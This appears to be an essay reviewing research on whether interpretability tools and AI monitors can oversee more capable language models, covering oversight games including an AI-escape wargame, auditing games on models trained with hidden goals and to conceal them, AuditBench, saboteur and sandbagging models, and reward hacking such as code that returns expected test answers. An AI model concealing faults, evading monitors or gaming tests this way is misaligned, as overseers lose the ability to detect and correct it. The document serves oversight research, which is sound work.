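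Weak checkers can be useful. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that many researchers have used feedback from small, specialised verifiers to improve some aspect of a strong language model. But a checker also has to check the right things. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine language models as safety monitors on a task where a 20-line program gets the best possible score. The models scored an average of 39.1 percentage points below that. Spelling out the procedure raised the average score from 58.9% to 83.8% for the seven models tested with and without it. The study did not find that more capable models did better, but with only nine models it could have detected only a large effect.

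The 20-line program, about as narrow as a tool can be, easily beat the general models. But its author already knew which comparison would expose the fault. Designers looking for unexpected faults don't know which comparison to make.

Relying on a single explainer is also risky because the explainer selects the evidence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes experiments in which a judge chose between answers with help from better-informed advisers. Judges were less accurate with one adviser, who had to defend the wrong answer half the time, than with two advisers arguing for opposite answers. When the lone adviser was human, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. An explainer with no side to defend can cause a similar problem if its summary leaves out an important passage, because even a careful reader of the summary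 will miss it.

### What looking inside adds

Some of the best evidence for reading activations comes from *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026), a study of monitors that read only text. The monitors read part of an AI agent's reasoning and predicted whether the agent would obey instructions an attacker had planted in its input. Weaker monitors missed things that stronger ones could find. They scored significantly below an estimate of the best achievable score in all 15 comparisons, while the stronger monitors did so in only 3 of 18.

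But even the stronger monitors could not detect planted instructions that the agent's reasoning didn't mention. The study examined cases where the agent was already set to obey the instructions after 30% of its reasoning, and two strong monitors both rated the risk as low. The reasoning up to that point did not mention the instructions in 3 of 6 such cases on a banking task and 6 of 9 on a workplace messaging task. A more capable monitor reading the same text can't solve this problem, but a tool that reads activations might.

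The secret-word models support the claim that a model cannot easily arrange its activations, since the word was still present in their activations when they did not reveal it. Ordinary training rewards a model's output, so it does not directly train the activations to appear harmless. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that verbalisers have another advantage. A verbaliser receives one activation instead of the whole conversation, so it has less opportunity to combine clues that the subject model had not yet combined.

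None of this guarantees that the tool reports what the activation contains, as the blind spots in Bersia and Gaintseva's specialist oracles showed.

### Missing concepts and shared flaws

Barez and colleagues use the term *interpretability gap* for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. A weak explainer could make the gap look smaller than it is. If a feature stands for an idea that the labelling model lacks, the model will probably give the feature the nearest familiar name, and designers will think they understand it. Neuron labels score lower in larger subject models, which fits this worry but doesn't prove it.

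Starting the explainer as a copy of the subject model largely solves the problem of missing concepts. Anthropic did this with a model that had learned about a fictional Oxford study during training. The explainer sometimes named the study, even though the texts used to train it to explain never mentioned it. A smaller, separate model would have had no way to learn the name.

The price is that a copy starts with the subject's weaknesses too. A different model may also share many of them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity of two models by comparing how often they agree with how often they would agree by chance. In its simplest form, the measure is

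similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, chance alone makes them agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree 91% of the time instead, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5.

Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on a multiple-choice version of the test, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%, compared with 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

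The researchers also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern, and also found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer or have the same base design. Using another company's model as the explainer should therefore help, but less than one might hope.

A tool can be trusted without a second tool to explain it if it is simple enough to inspect or has passed good tests with known answers. People trust thermometers, for example, because they can check them in melting ice and boiling water. This weakens the objection that using a tool to explain a model only moves the problem of trust back a step, though the objection still holds if each model is trusted only because another model approved it.

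### How oversight holds up as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured what happens when the overseer is less capable than the system it oversees. They had language models play four games between a "Guard", the overseer, and a "Houdini", which tries to get past it:

- *Mafia.* Five villagers, the Guards, talk among themselves and with one secret killer, the Houdini, and try to vote the killer out.
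- *Debate.* Two debaters defend opposite answers, and a judge, the Guard, picks one.
- *Backdoor Code.* The Houdini hides a fault in a program that still passes its normal tests, and the Guard inspects the code.
- *Wargames.* An AI tries to escape from a fictional company over five rounds while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates what happens.

The researchers gave each model a separate rating as Guard and as Houdini, using the Elo system from chess. The probability that the Guard wins is

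p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where G and H are the two players' ratings in that game. Equal ratings give 50%, and a Guard 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. For general ability, the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They then fitted lines to show how skill in each game changes with general ability.

The results varied between games. In Debate and Wargames, more capable Guards did better, while more capable Houdinis gained almost nothing. Both sides improved in Mafia, but the Guards improved faster. In Backdoor Code, the Houdinis gained much more than the Guards. The Guards still started with an advantage there, since even the strongest Houdinis did not clearly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest Guards. The stronger Houdinis did better because more of their backdoors worked, not because the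 backdoors were harder to spot.

Engels and colleagues then used the fitted lines to study *nested oversight*, in which a model that people trust oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose Guards have a 400-point advantage over Houdinis of equal general ability, and the final model is 400 points more capable than the first Guard. With one step, the two sides are level and oversight succeeds 50% of the time. Adding an intermediate model halfway between them in capability creates two steps, each of which succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. Adding a third step lowers the total to 56%. If Guards have no advantage, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps succeed 6% of the time.

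For the real games, the researchers estimated the success of the best possible chain when the final model is 400 points ahead in general ability:

| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the other games, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. These figures are extrapolations, since nobody ran a full chain. The Houdinis had also been told to misbehave, and the models date from early 2025 or before. The Guards were general models that read text, so the games don't test a narrow explainer that reads activations. Such an explainer would be most useful if it gave the Guard a large enough initial advantage for a chain to work.

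In related research on *weak-to-strong generalisation*, introduced in 2023, researchers train a strong model on labels written by a weaker one. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises the original finding that the strong model outperforms its weak teacher but falls short of its full ability. Researchers measure success by the share of this performance gap that the strong model recovers. For example, if the teacher scores 60% and the strong model scores 70%, but would have scored 80% with correct labels, it has recovered half the gap.

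Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap on a chat dataset in a week, and that a team of Claude agents then reached 97%. The trained models were small, though, and Anthropic found that the agents exploited the scoring in ways it had not anticipated. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results did not carry over to production.

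These experiments are relevant to verbalisers, whose human trainers can't read activations and so must supply imperfect labels. But they measure whether a student answers correctly on a task with known answers, which is easier to establish than whether it describes an activation truthfully. There is also little experience of such methods in real use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) stated that there was no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using protocols for weak models to oversee strong ones in production.

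### The most expressive tools are the least narrow

The debate about weak explainers applies to only some of the tools in use:

| Tool | Size relative to the subject | Copy of the subject? | Can people inspect how it works? | Tests with known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Tiny | No | Yes, though its list of numbers is long | Yes, on labelled examples |
| Labelled feature list | Usually much smaller, plus a separate model that writes labels | No | The arithmetic, but not how the labelling model chose its words | Some, such as artificial neurons with known meanings |
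| Activation oracle | About the same | Usually | No | Yes, such as secret words |
| Natural language autoencoder | About 1.7 times as large | Yes, both parts start as copies | No | For facts about the text and planted secrets, but not for most claims about thinking |
| Investigator agent | Any size, often more capable | Not usually | No, but people can read its steps and repeat its experiments | Yes, on models with planted faults |

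Tools lower in the table can express more, from a probe's single number to an agent's written report, but they are also more like the systems they are supposed to explain. The autoencoder in the table is larger than the model it explains because it contains one full copy of that model and about two-thirds of a second copy.

The agent is the least narrow, since it is usually a general language model with a set of tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for instance, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate a version of the older Claude Haiku 3.5. People can still trust an agent's findings without trusting its judgement if they can repeat the experiments behind them, whereas a verbaliser's description doesn't come with experiments to repeat.

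A tool simple enough to inspect has to be a probe or a feature list, which leaves most of the interpretation to people. Getting a readable account of a model's reasoning requires a large neural network, which people can trust only as far as its test results allow.

### When training rewards a good explanation

Designers who read a worrying explanation may try to fix the model by training it until the explanation improves. This training can remove either the fault itself or only the signs of it that the explainer detects, and the model earns the same reward in both cases.

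Suppose that 500 of 1,000 models have a fault, and that a tool finds 450 of them with no false alarms. Of the 550 models with clean reports, 50 (9%) are faulty. Now suppose the designers retrain the 450 until the tool finds nothing. Half of them lose the fault, and the other half keep it in a form the tool can't detect. All 1,000 models now have clean reports, and 275 (27.5%) are faulty. Retraining has reduced the number of faulty models from 500 to 275, but the reports no longer help distinguish them from the rest.

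This can happen without the model intending anything, because training reinforces whatever behavior earns a high reward. Capable models may also learn to get around a monitor on purpose, as *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) warned.

OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its automated graders do not have access to the chain of thought, so they can't directly reward reasoning that merely looks good. Some indirect pressure remains, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answers, and training that changes the answers may also change the reasoning. The policy also can't protect the chain of thought from other changes, such as a new design that lets a model do more of its work without writing it down.

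Activations face the same danger if designers include a white-box tool in the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a natural language autoencoder takes too much compute to run on every token of a production training run, while probes and sparse autoencoders might take little enough. These are also the easiest tools to inspect, and their lower compute needs make them the easiest to spoil in this way. Choosing between finished versions of a model by how good their explanations look applies a milder form of the same pressure. Designers could guard against both by keeping at least one explainer out of both training and selection, and using it only for a final check.

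### How a tool could earn trust

Medical laboratories test a new blood test on samples whose status somebody else knows and count the mistakes, rather than accepting it because its results sound plausible. An explainer could be tested the same way. One team would prepare a set of models, some with a planted fault and some without, and agree in advance what counts as a correct finding. A second team would use the tool without knowing which models had the fault.

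The result should include both the share of faults the tool misses and the share of sound models it wrongly flags. Small tests leave both rates uncertain. If a tool finds all 30 of 30 planted faults, its true miss rate could still be as high as 9.5% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 planted faults with no misses. Even then, the rate applies only to faults similar to those in the test. Most white-box tools are also fitted to one subject model, so designers would have to repeat at least part of the test for each new model.

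A second tool can make up for some of the first one's misses, provided that it misses different things. If each tool misses a share *m* of faults, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ · m · (1 − m)

For two tools that each miss 100 of 1,000 faults:

| Correlation between their misses | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 |
| 0.56 | 60 |
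| 1 (the same blind spot) | 100 |

A second tool that has the same blind spot as the first finds nothing new. It can also do harm, because designers may take the two tools' agreement as confirmation.

Researchers have measured the middle row's correlation in current language models, though on a different task. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

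Adding more judges of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that *n* judges are worth:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one statement follows from another. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent models with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The correct answer was defined as the one most of 100 people chose, so some of the shared errors may reflect ambiguous questions, but Kohli found that difficulty explained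 only a small part of the shortfall.

Mixing different kinds of judge works better. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the number of effective votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority vote's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. But GPT, Claude and Grok by themselves reached 93.3%, so a new judge has to be accurate as well as different.

The same reasoning favours combining explainers that work in different ways, such as a probe, a verbaliser and an experiment on the model's behaviour. An activation oracle and a natural language autoencoder that both began as copies of the subject are a less promising pair. Their errors could be more or less correlated than the judges' errors, and designers shouldn't guess the correlation from how different the tools look. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared mistakes on a small set of examples with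 trusted answers before relying on agreement. For explainers, that would mean running every tool on the same planted faults and counting the faults that every tool misses.

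## Do the tools find faults that researchers have planted?

Researchers have run blind tests with planted faults. In an *auditing game*, investigators look for a model's hidden behaviour or goal, and the team that planted it scores their report.

The game tests whether a tool's output is useful as well as true. An explainer may produce many true statements that help nobody, but it gets credit only if investigators who have it find the fault more often than those who don't.

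### Four teams and one hidden goal

In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), the hidden goal involved a *reward model*, an AI that imitates human judgements of a chatbot's answers. During training, the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly, so it can get higher scores by exploiting any systematic mistake in the scoring.

The researchers invented 52 such mistakes. One was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even for an omelette. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented all 52 as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model then exploited the other five as well. Nothing connected the 52 behaviours except the belief that reward models liked them, so the researchers concluded that the model had learned a general goal of pleasing reward models. It readily admitted this when asked, so they had to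 train it to keep the goal secret.

Four teams then investigated the model, with different levels of access to its internals and training data. After a period of open investigation, each team learned of one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the model's other behaviours with the same cause.

The teams chatted with the model and collected its odd replies. They asked it to rate its own character, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They wrote the opening words of its answers as though it were making private notes, and it sometimes revealed that it was taking care not to mention reward models. Some teams used a sparse autoencoder to see which features were active.

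The three teams with access to the training data found the cause and all 52 behaviours, and the team without it failed. The successful teams found the few documents about the biases, then got the complete list by reading those documents or questioning the model, so they didn't have to work out the other behaviours from the cause.

The fastest team needed one researcher for 90 minutes. It gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features until it found one for reward-model bias, which led to the documents. Anthropic later found the same documents without using the model's features, by entering the same sentence into an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query.

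The sparse autoencoder did better from a less helpful starting point, the model's recipe for a chocolate omelette. A search based on that recipe finds only more recipes, but some of the features active while the model wrote it were for reward-model bias. Switching these features on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from only four teams. It also points out that a real fault may not have a small set of documents that explains it.

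### Replacing the teams with agents

Human auditors are scarce, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the test. In July 2025, Anthropic gave the same model to an investigator agent that could hold conversations, search the training data and look at features. The agent found the planted fault in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its early ideas, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings. That raised the success rate to 42%.

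Extra attempts would help even if the agents learned nothing from each other. If each run has an independent 13% chance of success, there is a 75% chance that at least one of ten runs is correct. But somebody would have to recognise the correct answer among about nine wrong ones.

The researchers had used this case while developing the agent, so its success rate may be lower on unfamiliar models. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents could succeed using features from a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the faulty model, but failed when the autoencoder's training data left out the documents about the biases.

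Another agent from the same project held hundreds of conversations in parallel to look for faults. It found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in other models, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

### AuditBench

Testing tools on a single faulty model can't show which ones work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 faulty models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, appear in many conversations, while others appear only in particular circumstances. One model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, another invents citations about AI safety, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

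The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained one version of the model on a mix of 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown the behaviour.

They then trained each version not to confess, again in two ways. The gentler method gave the model evasive answers to imitate. The stronger one also gave it examples of confessions to avoid. With 14 behaviours, each planted in two ways and hidden in two ways, this produced 56 models. In the figures Sheshadri and colleagues first published, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before this training and about 2% after the stronger method. For models trained on conversations, the rate fell from about 9% to 1%.

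The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and change the model's general instructions, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one of these tools:

- *Text completion* removes the chat format and has the model continue a piece of raw text.
- *User sampling* has the model write the user's message instead of its own reply.
- *Prefilling* forces the model's answer to begin with chosen words.
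- *Assisted versions* of these three have a second language model write 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, run them all and return the results.
- *Petri*, which Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced, uses AI agents to test a model in many scenarios. The investigator could read 50 of the resulting conversations.
- *White-box tools* were a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens, an activation oracle, and two kinds of *steering*, which adds a direction to the model's activations to push it towards honesty or towards confessing.

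The agent investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then listed ten possible hidden behaviours. A run counted as a success if another language model judged any of the ten to be right. The experiment took 11,648 runs, with 16 for every combination of model and configuration. Success is a weaker result than it sounds, because nine of the ten guesses can be wrong and designers would have to test them all.

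| What the agent had in addition to conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5–35.0% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

These figures come from a revised version of the study. The researchers repeated every experiment after finding an error in some of the models. The original results, from March 2026, were similar, with about 37% for the plain agent and over 50% for the best tools.

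The black-box tools were useful only when a second model wrote the prompts, and even then the gain depended heavily on how the tested model had learned its behaviour. Assisted text completion found the fault in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, and the four groups are the same size, so it must have averaged about 31% on the models trained on conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the tool matches the format of the training documents. A model trained on thousands of reports about its own fault may write another when asked to continue a raw text, but a model with a real fault may not have been trained on any such reports.

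White-box tools also did best on the easiest models:

| Source of the behaviour | Training against confession | Average change in success with a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Gentler | Up 6.7 percentage points |
| Conversations | Gentler | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | Down 3.8 points |

Activation oracles were among the strongest white-box tools. On the easiest group, they beat the plain agent for 8 of the 14 behaviours. The most striking case was a model that criticised proposed AI regulations. The agent identified this behaviour in 14 of 16 runs with an oracle and 1 of 16 without (none in the March version). With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8 runs, because features about AI governance led it to ask about AI policy. But assisted prefilling and assisted text completion, which don't use the model's internals,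 each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

No white-box tool helped the agent investigate the model that praised Anthropic's staff. Using assisted user sampling, the agent found that behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted it. When the model had to write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then checked how the model treated people from different companies.

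The hardest group of models had learned from conversations and received the stronger training against confession. On these models, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than conversation alone, and the best gained only 2.1 percentage points. Designers don't know which of the four groups their own system most resembles, so a tool's success on the easy groups shouldn't reassure them much.

### Why good evidence may not help the agent

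Some tools produced evidence of the fault but still failed to help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. To measure it, they ran each tool on fixed prompts without the agent. They then told Claude Sonnet 4.5 what the hidden behaviour was and asked whether each output was strong evidence for it.

This test is much easier than an audit because the judge already knows which fault was planted. When one model could not solve a programming problem, it cheated by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. Its sparse autoencoder features included one for the format of competitive programming problems. That feature looks like evidence of cheating to someone who knows about it, but the agents that saw it asked generic questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. Agents also misread evidence in plain English. Petri's summaries of another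 model described its growing enthusiasm over a conversation, which was the planted behaviour, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy.

In other cases the agents barely used the tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the ordinary version of text completion, they never called it. When they used prefilling, they often made the model begin with words it would probably have chosen anyway. The assisted versions avoided this problem by trying many varied prompts in one step.

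A tool can also distract an agent from a method that works. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model themselves about a third as often as the plain agent. Half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. The agents with summaries were better than the plain agent at finding a model that gave in to users who were wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but worse at finding one that withheld information to protect animals (37 of 64, down from 60). Steering towards honesty was more harmful because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agents followed up these false confessions.

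The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the tools that read activations. The agent could give the assisted black-box tools a hint about what to look for, but the sparse autoencoder, logit lens and oracle returned results for the same 50 general prompts every time. An agent that noticed something odd therefore could not examine the activations behind it. Haiku 4.5 is also a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve.

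### An audit with a natural language autoencoder

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their agent more freedom when they tested natural language autoencoders on the reward-model case. The agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could get the model to put chocolate in a recipe and read descriptions of the model's activations as it wrote. In successful runs, some of these descriptions referred to the behaviour as a case of "known reward model biases".

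The agent won if it showed that the model knew about the biases as a documented phenomenon. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with the autoencoder but no access to the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time. Without the autoencoder they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. So in 100 investigations, agents with the autoencoder would make roughly ten more correct diagnoses but still fail at least 85 times. The 13% from Anthropic's earlier agents isn't comparable, because those agents could search the training data and the researchers used a different model and grading rules.

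The incriminating documents described the fictional Oxford study. The autoencoder had information about that study only because it started as a copy of the faulty model, so it wasn't searching for the documents. The test is reasonable because developers would use the method in the same way on their own systems.

Other parts of the set-up may have made the result look better than it would be in practice. The researchers chose a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Auditors of a new system would not know which layer to choose, and the output from autoencoders for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the reward model behind them. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which was sensible but helped the kind of tool they were testing.

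The autoencoder's benefit again depended on which training data the agents could search. When they could search only data from the first stage of training, which contained the documents, many searched for "reward model" and found the answer almost immediately, and the autoencoder gave them no benefit. Agents with data from every stage did worse because they expected the fault to come from the later stages and mostly searched there, but the autoencoder did help them.

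Agents with the autoencoder were better at explaining the odd behaviour they had already seen. They did not find significantly more of the 52 behaviours, although knowing the cause might be expected to help an agent predict what else the model would do.

### Where activation oracles failed

The original study of these tools, *Activation Oracles*, reported that they matched or beat specialised methods on most of the tasks it tried. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* is much less encouraging. It tested publicly released oracles for Qwen3 models on three tasks where working out the nearby text could not give away the answer:

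- *Arithmetic.* The oracle had to predict the answer to a problem before the model wrote any of it. It gave the same handful of numbers whatever the problem was.
- *Hidden flattery.* Some chains of thought defended an answer that the model had changed to suit the user, without mentioning the user. The oracle could not reliably tell these from honest ones.
- *An incomplete puzzle.* The model received a logic puzzle with a key fact missing, and the oracle had to say what was confusing it. It could not.

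The oracles performed at or near chance on all three. They did better at explaining why a model had abandoned a line of reasoning, but results after the researchers edited the text suggested that the correct answers mostly repeated nearby keywords. The oracles also showed some skill when choosing from a list of possible reasons, and when detecting deliberate changes to the model's activations before those changes affected its writing.

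The study describes the limitations as fixable, and the newer oracles that Bauer and colleagues trained are modestly better. But it's hard to explain why the same kind of tool raised an agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 14 in 16 but failed to distinguish flattery from honest reasoning.

### Why the results differ

One reason is that the oracle's own answer had to be right in the arithmetic task, while in AuditBench the oracle needed only to suggest a subject. If it mentioned regulation, for example, the agent could ask the model about AI laws and discover the rest through conversation. A vague answer was enough, and a wrong one wasted only a few questions.

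The oracles in AuditBench also had many more chances to detect a planted behaviour, because they gave five answers at every token of 50 prompts. A planted behaviour may leave some trace in many of those activations, whereas a number that a model is calculating may be present only briefly. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it.

The two auditing experiments also had different goals. In AuditBench, investigators had to find what the model did wrong, which they could observe with the right prompt. In the reward-model experiment, the odd behaviours were easy to find, but their common cause was hidden. Reading the model's activations should have a greater advantage when investigators are looking for a cause, and it did in the reward-model experiment.

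However, outputs are not always enough to find a behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game from 2025, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Such a model can simply look incompetent to someone who sees only its outputs.

### What planted faults cannot show

A planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each model for one narrow behaviour, and other researchers have found that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. A fault that develops gradually during ordinary training could be spread more widely. AuditBench also used a sparse autoencoder fitted to the original Llama, which had no planted fault. The developers of a new system may have no fault-free version to fit their tools to, and Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles did worst when trained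 on models that already had the secret.

Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. The AuditBench models were specifically trained not to confess. A model with a natural fault might not conceal it, and a few direct questions might then reveal it. Some differences make planted faults easier to find and others make them harder, so the success rates can't be treated as either an upper or a lower limit for real systems.

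The investigators also know that there is a fault to find, as in the game that Olah's team played. An AuditBench agent has to name ten possible faults, and it would name ten even for a model that had none. The experiment therefore measures how often the tools miss a fault but not how often they raise a false alarm.

In another Anthropic auditing game, a human auditor working with an agent examined five models and had to predict which were saboteurs. Three sabotaged work inside Anthropic but generally behaved normally elsewhere, and two were harmless. Including harmless models brings the test closer to a designer's real problem, but five models are too few to measure a false-alarm rate. Someone who knew there were three saboteurs would have a one in ten chance of guessing all three correctly. The saboteurs also weren't trained to hide what they did.

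AuditBench contained one fault that nobody had planted. After building the models, the researchers had a language model scan 11,060 transcripts of the agents' investigations for unintended behaviour. The scan showed that some of the AuditBench models kept writing after the end of an answer and invented a reply from the user. A more targeted check flagged 2,240 transcripts, all but five of them from models with the stronger training against confession. The researchers traced the fault to that training data, where an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's answer. Because of this error, they retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

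The scan also flagged other strange behaviours, but the researchers could not reliably reproduce any of them in about 17,000 further attempts. It did find a real fault without being given a description of it, but that fault appeared in a fifth of the transcripts and was visible to anyone who read them.

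## Do explanations help anyone predict what a model will do next?

An auditor who finds a planted fault learns about something the model already does, but designers also want to know what it will do with untried inputs. The proposal's third premise is that explanations help them predict this. Researchers have tested the premise directly by asking people, or other language models, to predict a model's output with and without an explanation.

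### Measuring what an explanation adds

A model is *simulatable* to the extent that someone can predict its output on new inputs. Experiments usually set one of two tasks. In *forward simulation*, a person studies examples of the model's behaviour and predicts its output on new inputs. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person sees one input and the model's output, and predicts the output after the input is changed. Weld and Bansal argue in *Intelligible Artificial Intelligence* that answering such "what if" questions is the better test of whether people understand a model. This test is also less demanding, because someone who can predict every output can predict the effect of any change, but the reverse isn't true.

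The *simulatability gain* is the difference an explanation makes:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

A predictor who is already right 95% of the time can't gain much, so some researchers divide by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without the explanation)

If an explanation raises a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 percentage points. The normalised gain is the share of errors removed, which is 9/30, or 30%.

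A careless experiment can produce a large gain from a useless explanation. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, were the first to combine the following controls:

- *The explanation must not give away the answer.* LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one decision, also produces an estimate of the subject model's output. Anyone who sees LIME's results for a test input can read the answer off them, so people should see explanations only for other inputs.
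- *The baseline must include the same examples.* Otherwise, some of the gain may come from seeing more of the model's behaviour.
- *Guessing the truth must not work.* If a model is right about 90% of film reviews, anyone who can understand a review can predict the model 90% of the time without knowing anything about it. Hase and Bansal chose inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them.
- *Everyone must answer every question.* If people can skip questions, an explanation that covers only a few easy cases gets too high a score.

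### Few explanations helped people

Hase and Bansal tested whether explanations helped 32 undergraduates predict the output of two small neural networks. The students had all taken a course in computer science or statistics. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples of a network's behaviour and predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the output on those new inputs again.

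Each student used either LIME or one of four other kinds of explanation. Anchor gives a rule under which the network's answer almost always stays the same. A "prototype" explanation shows the stored example most similar to the input, and a "decision boundary" explanation shows edits that would reverse the network's answer. The last kind combined all the others.

| Explanation | Change in forward accuracy (baseline 69.7%) | Change in counterfactual accuracy (baseline 63.1%) |
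|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.7 points | +5.3 points |
| Anchor | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the 9.5-point gain was statistically significant. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of data instead, LIME had a significant gain of 11.3 points on the census records. But the two groupings involve 20 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold, about one in 20 would appear significant by chance if no method helped. The margins of error were also around ten points either way, so the experiment may have been too small to detect real benefits from some methods. The prototype result is also limited because its explanations came from a network built to produce them, not from a separate tool.

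In one failure, a network had rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor's rule was that the rating stays positive as long as the word "bittersweet" is present. Students then had to predict the rating of an altered review that began "A teary film". The rule didn't help them because it gave a condition that was *sufficient* for a positive rating, and they needed to know whether it was also *necessary*. The network's rating changed to negative, and only 7 of 13 student predictions were right.

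The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the network's output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more accurate predictions. A tool's makers therefore can't show that its explanations are useful by asking users whether they like them.

### A clear model with unnoticed mistakes

Some of the difficulty might come from explanations that describe a network badly. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by using a model simple enough to show people in full. The model estimated the price of New York apartments by adding up a fixed amount for each feature, such as $350,000 for every bathroom. Participants saw a version with either two features or eight. Half of each group saw the amounts, and the other half saw only the model's estimates. The two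 versions gave the same estimates for nearly all the apartments in the experiment, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those given a model saw its estimates and the real prices for 10 apartments, then predicted its estimates for 12 more. People who could see the two-feature formula made the smallest errors. This clearly supports the third premise, although a model this simple needs no explainer.

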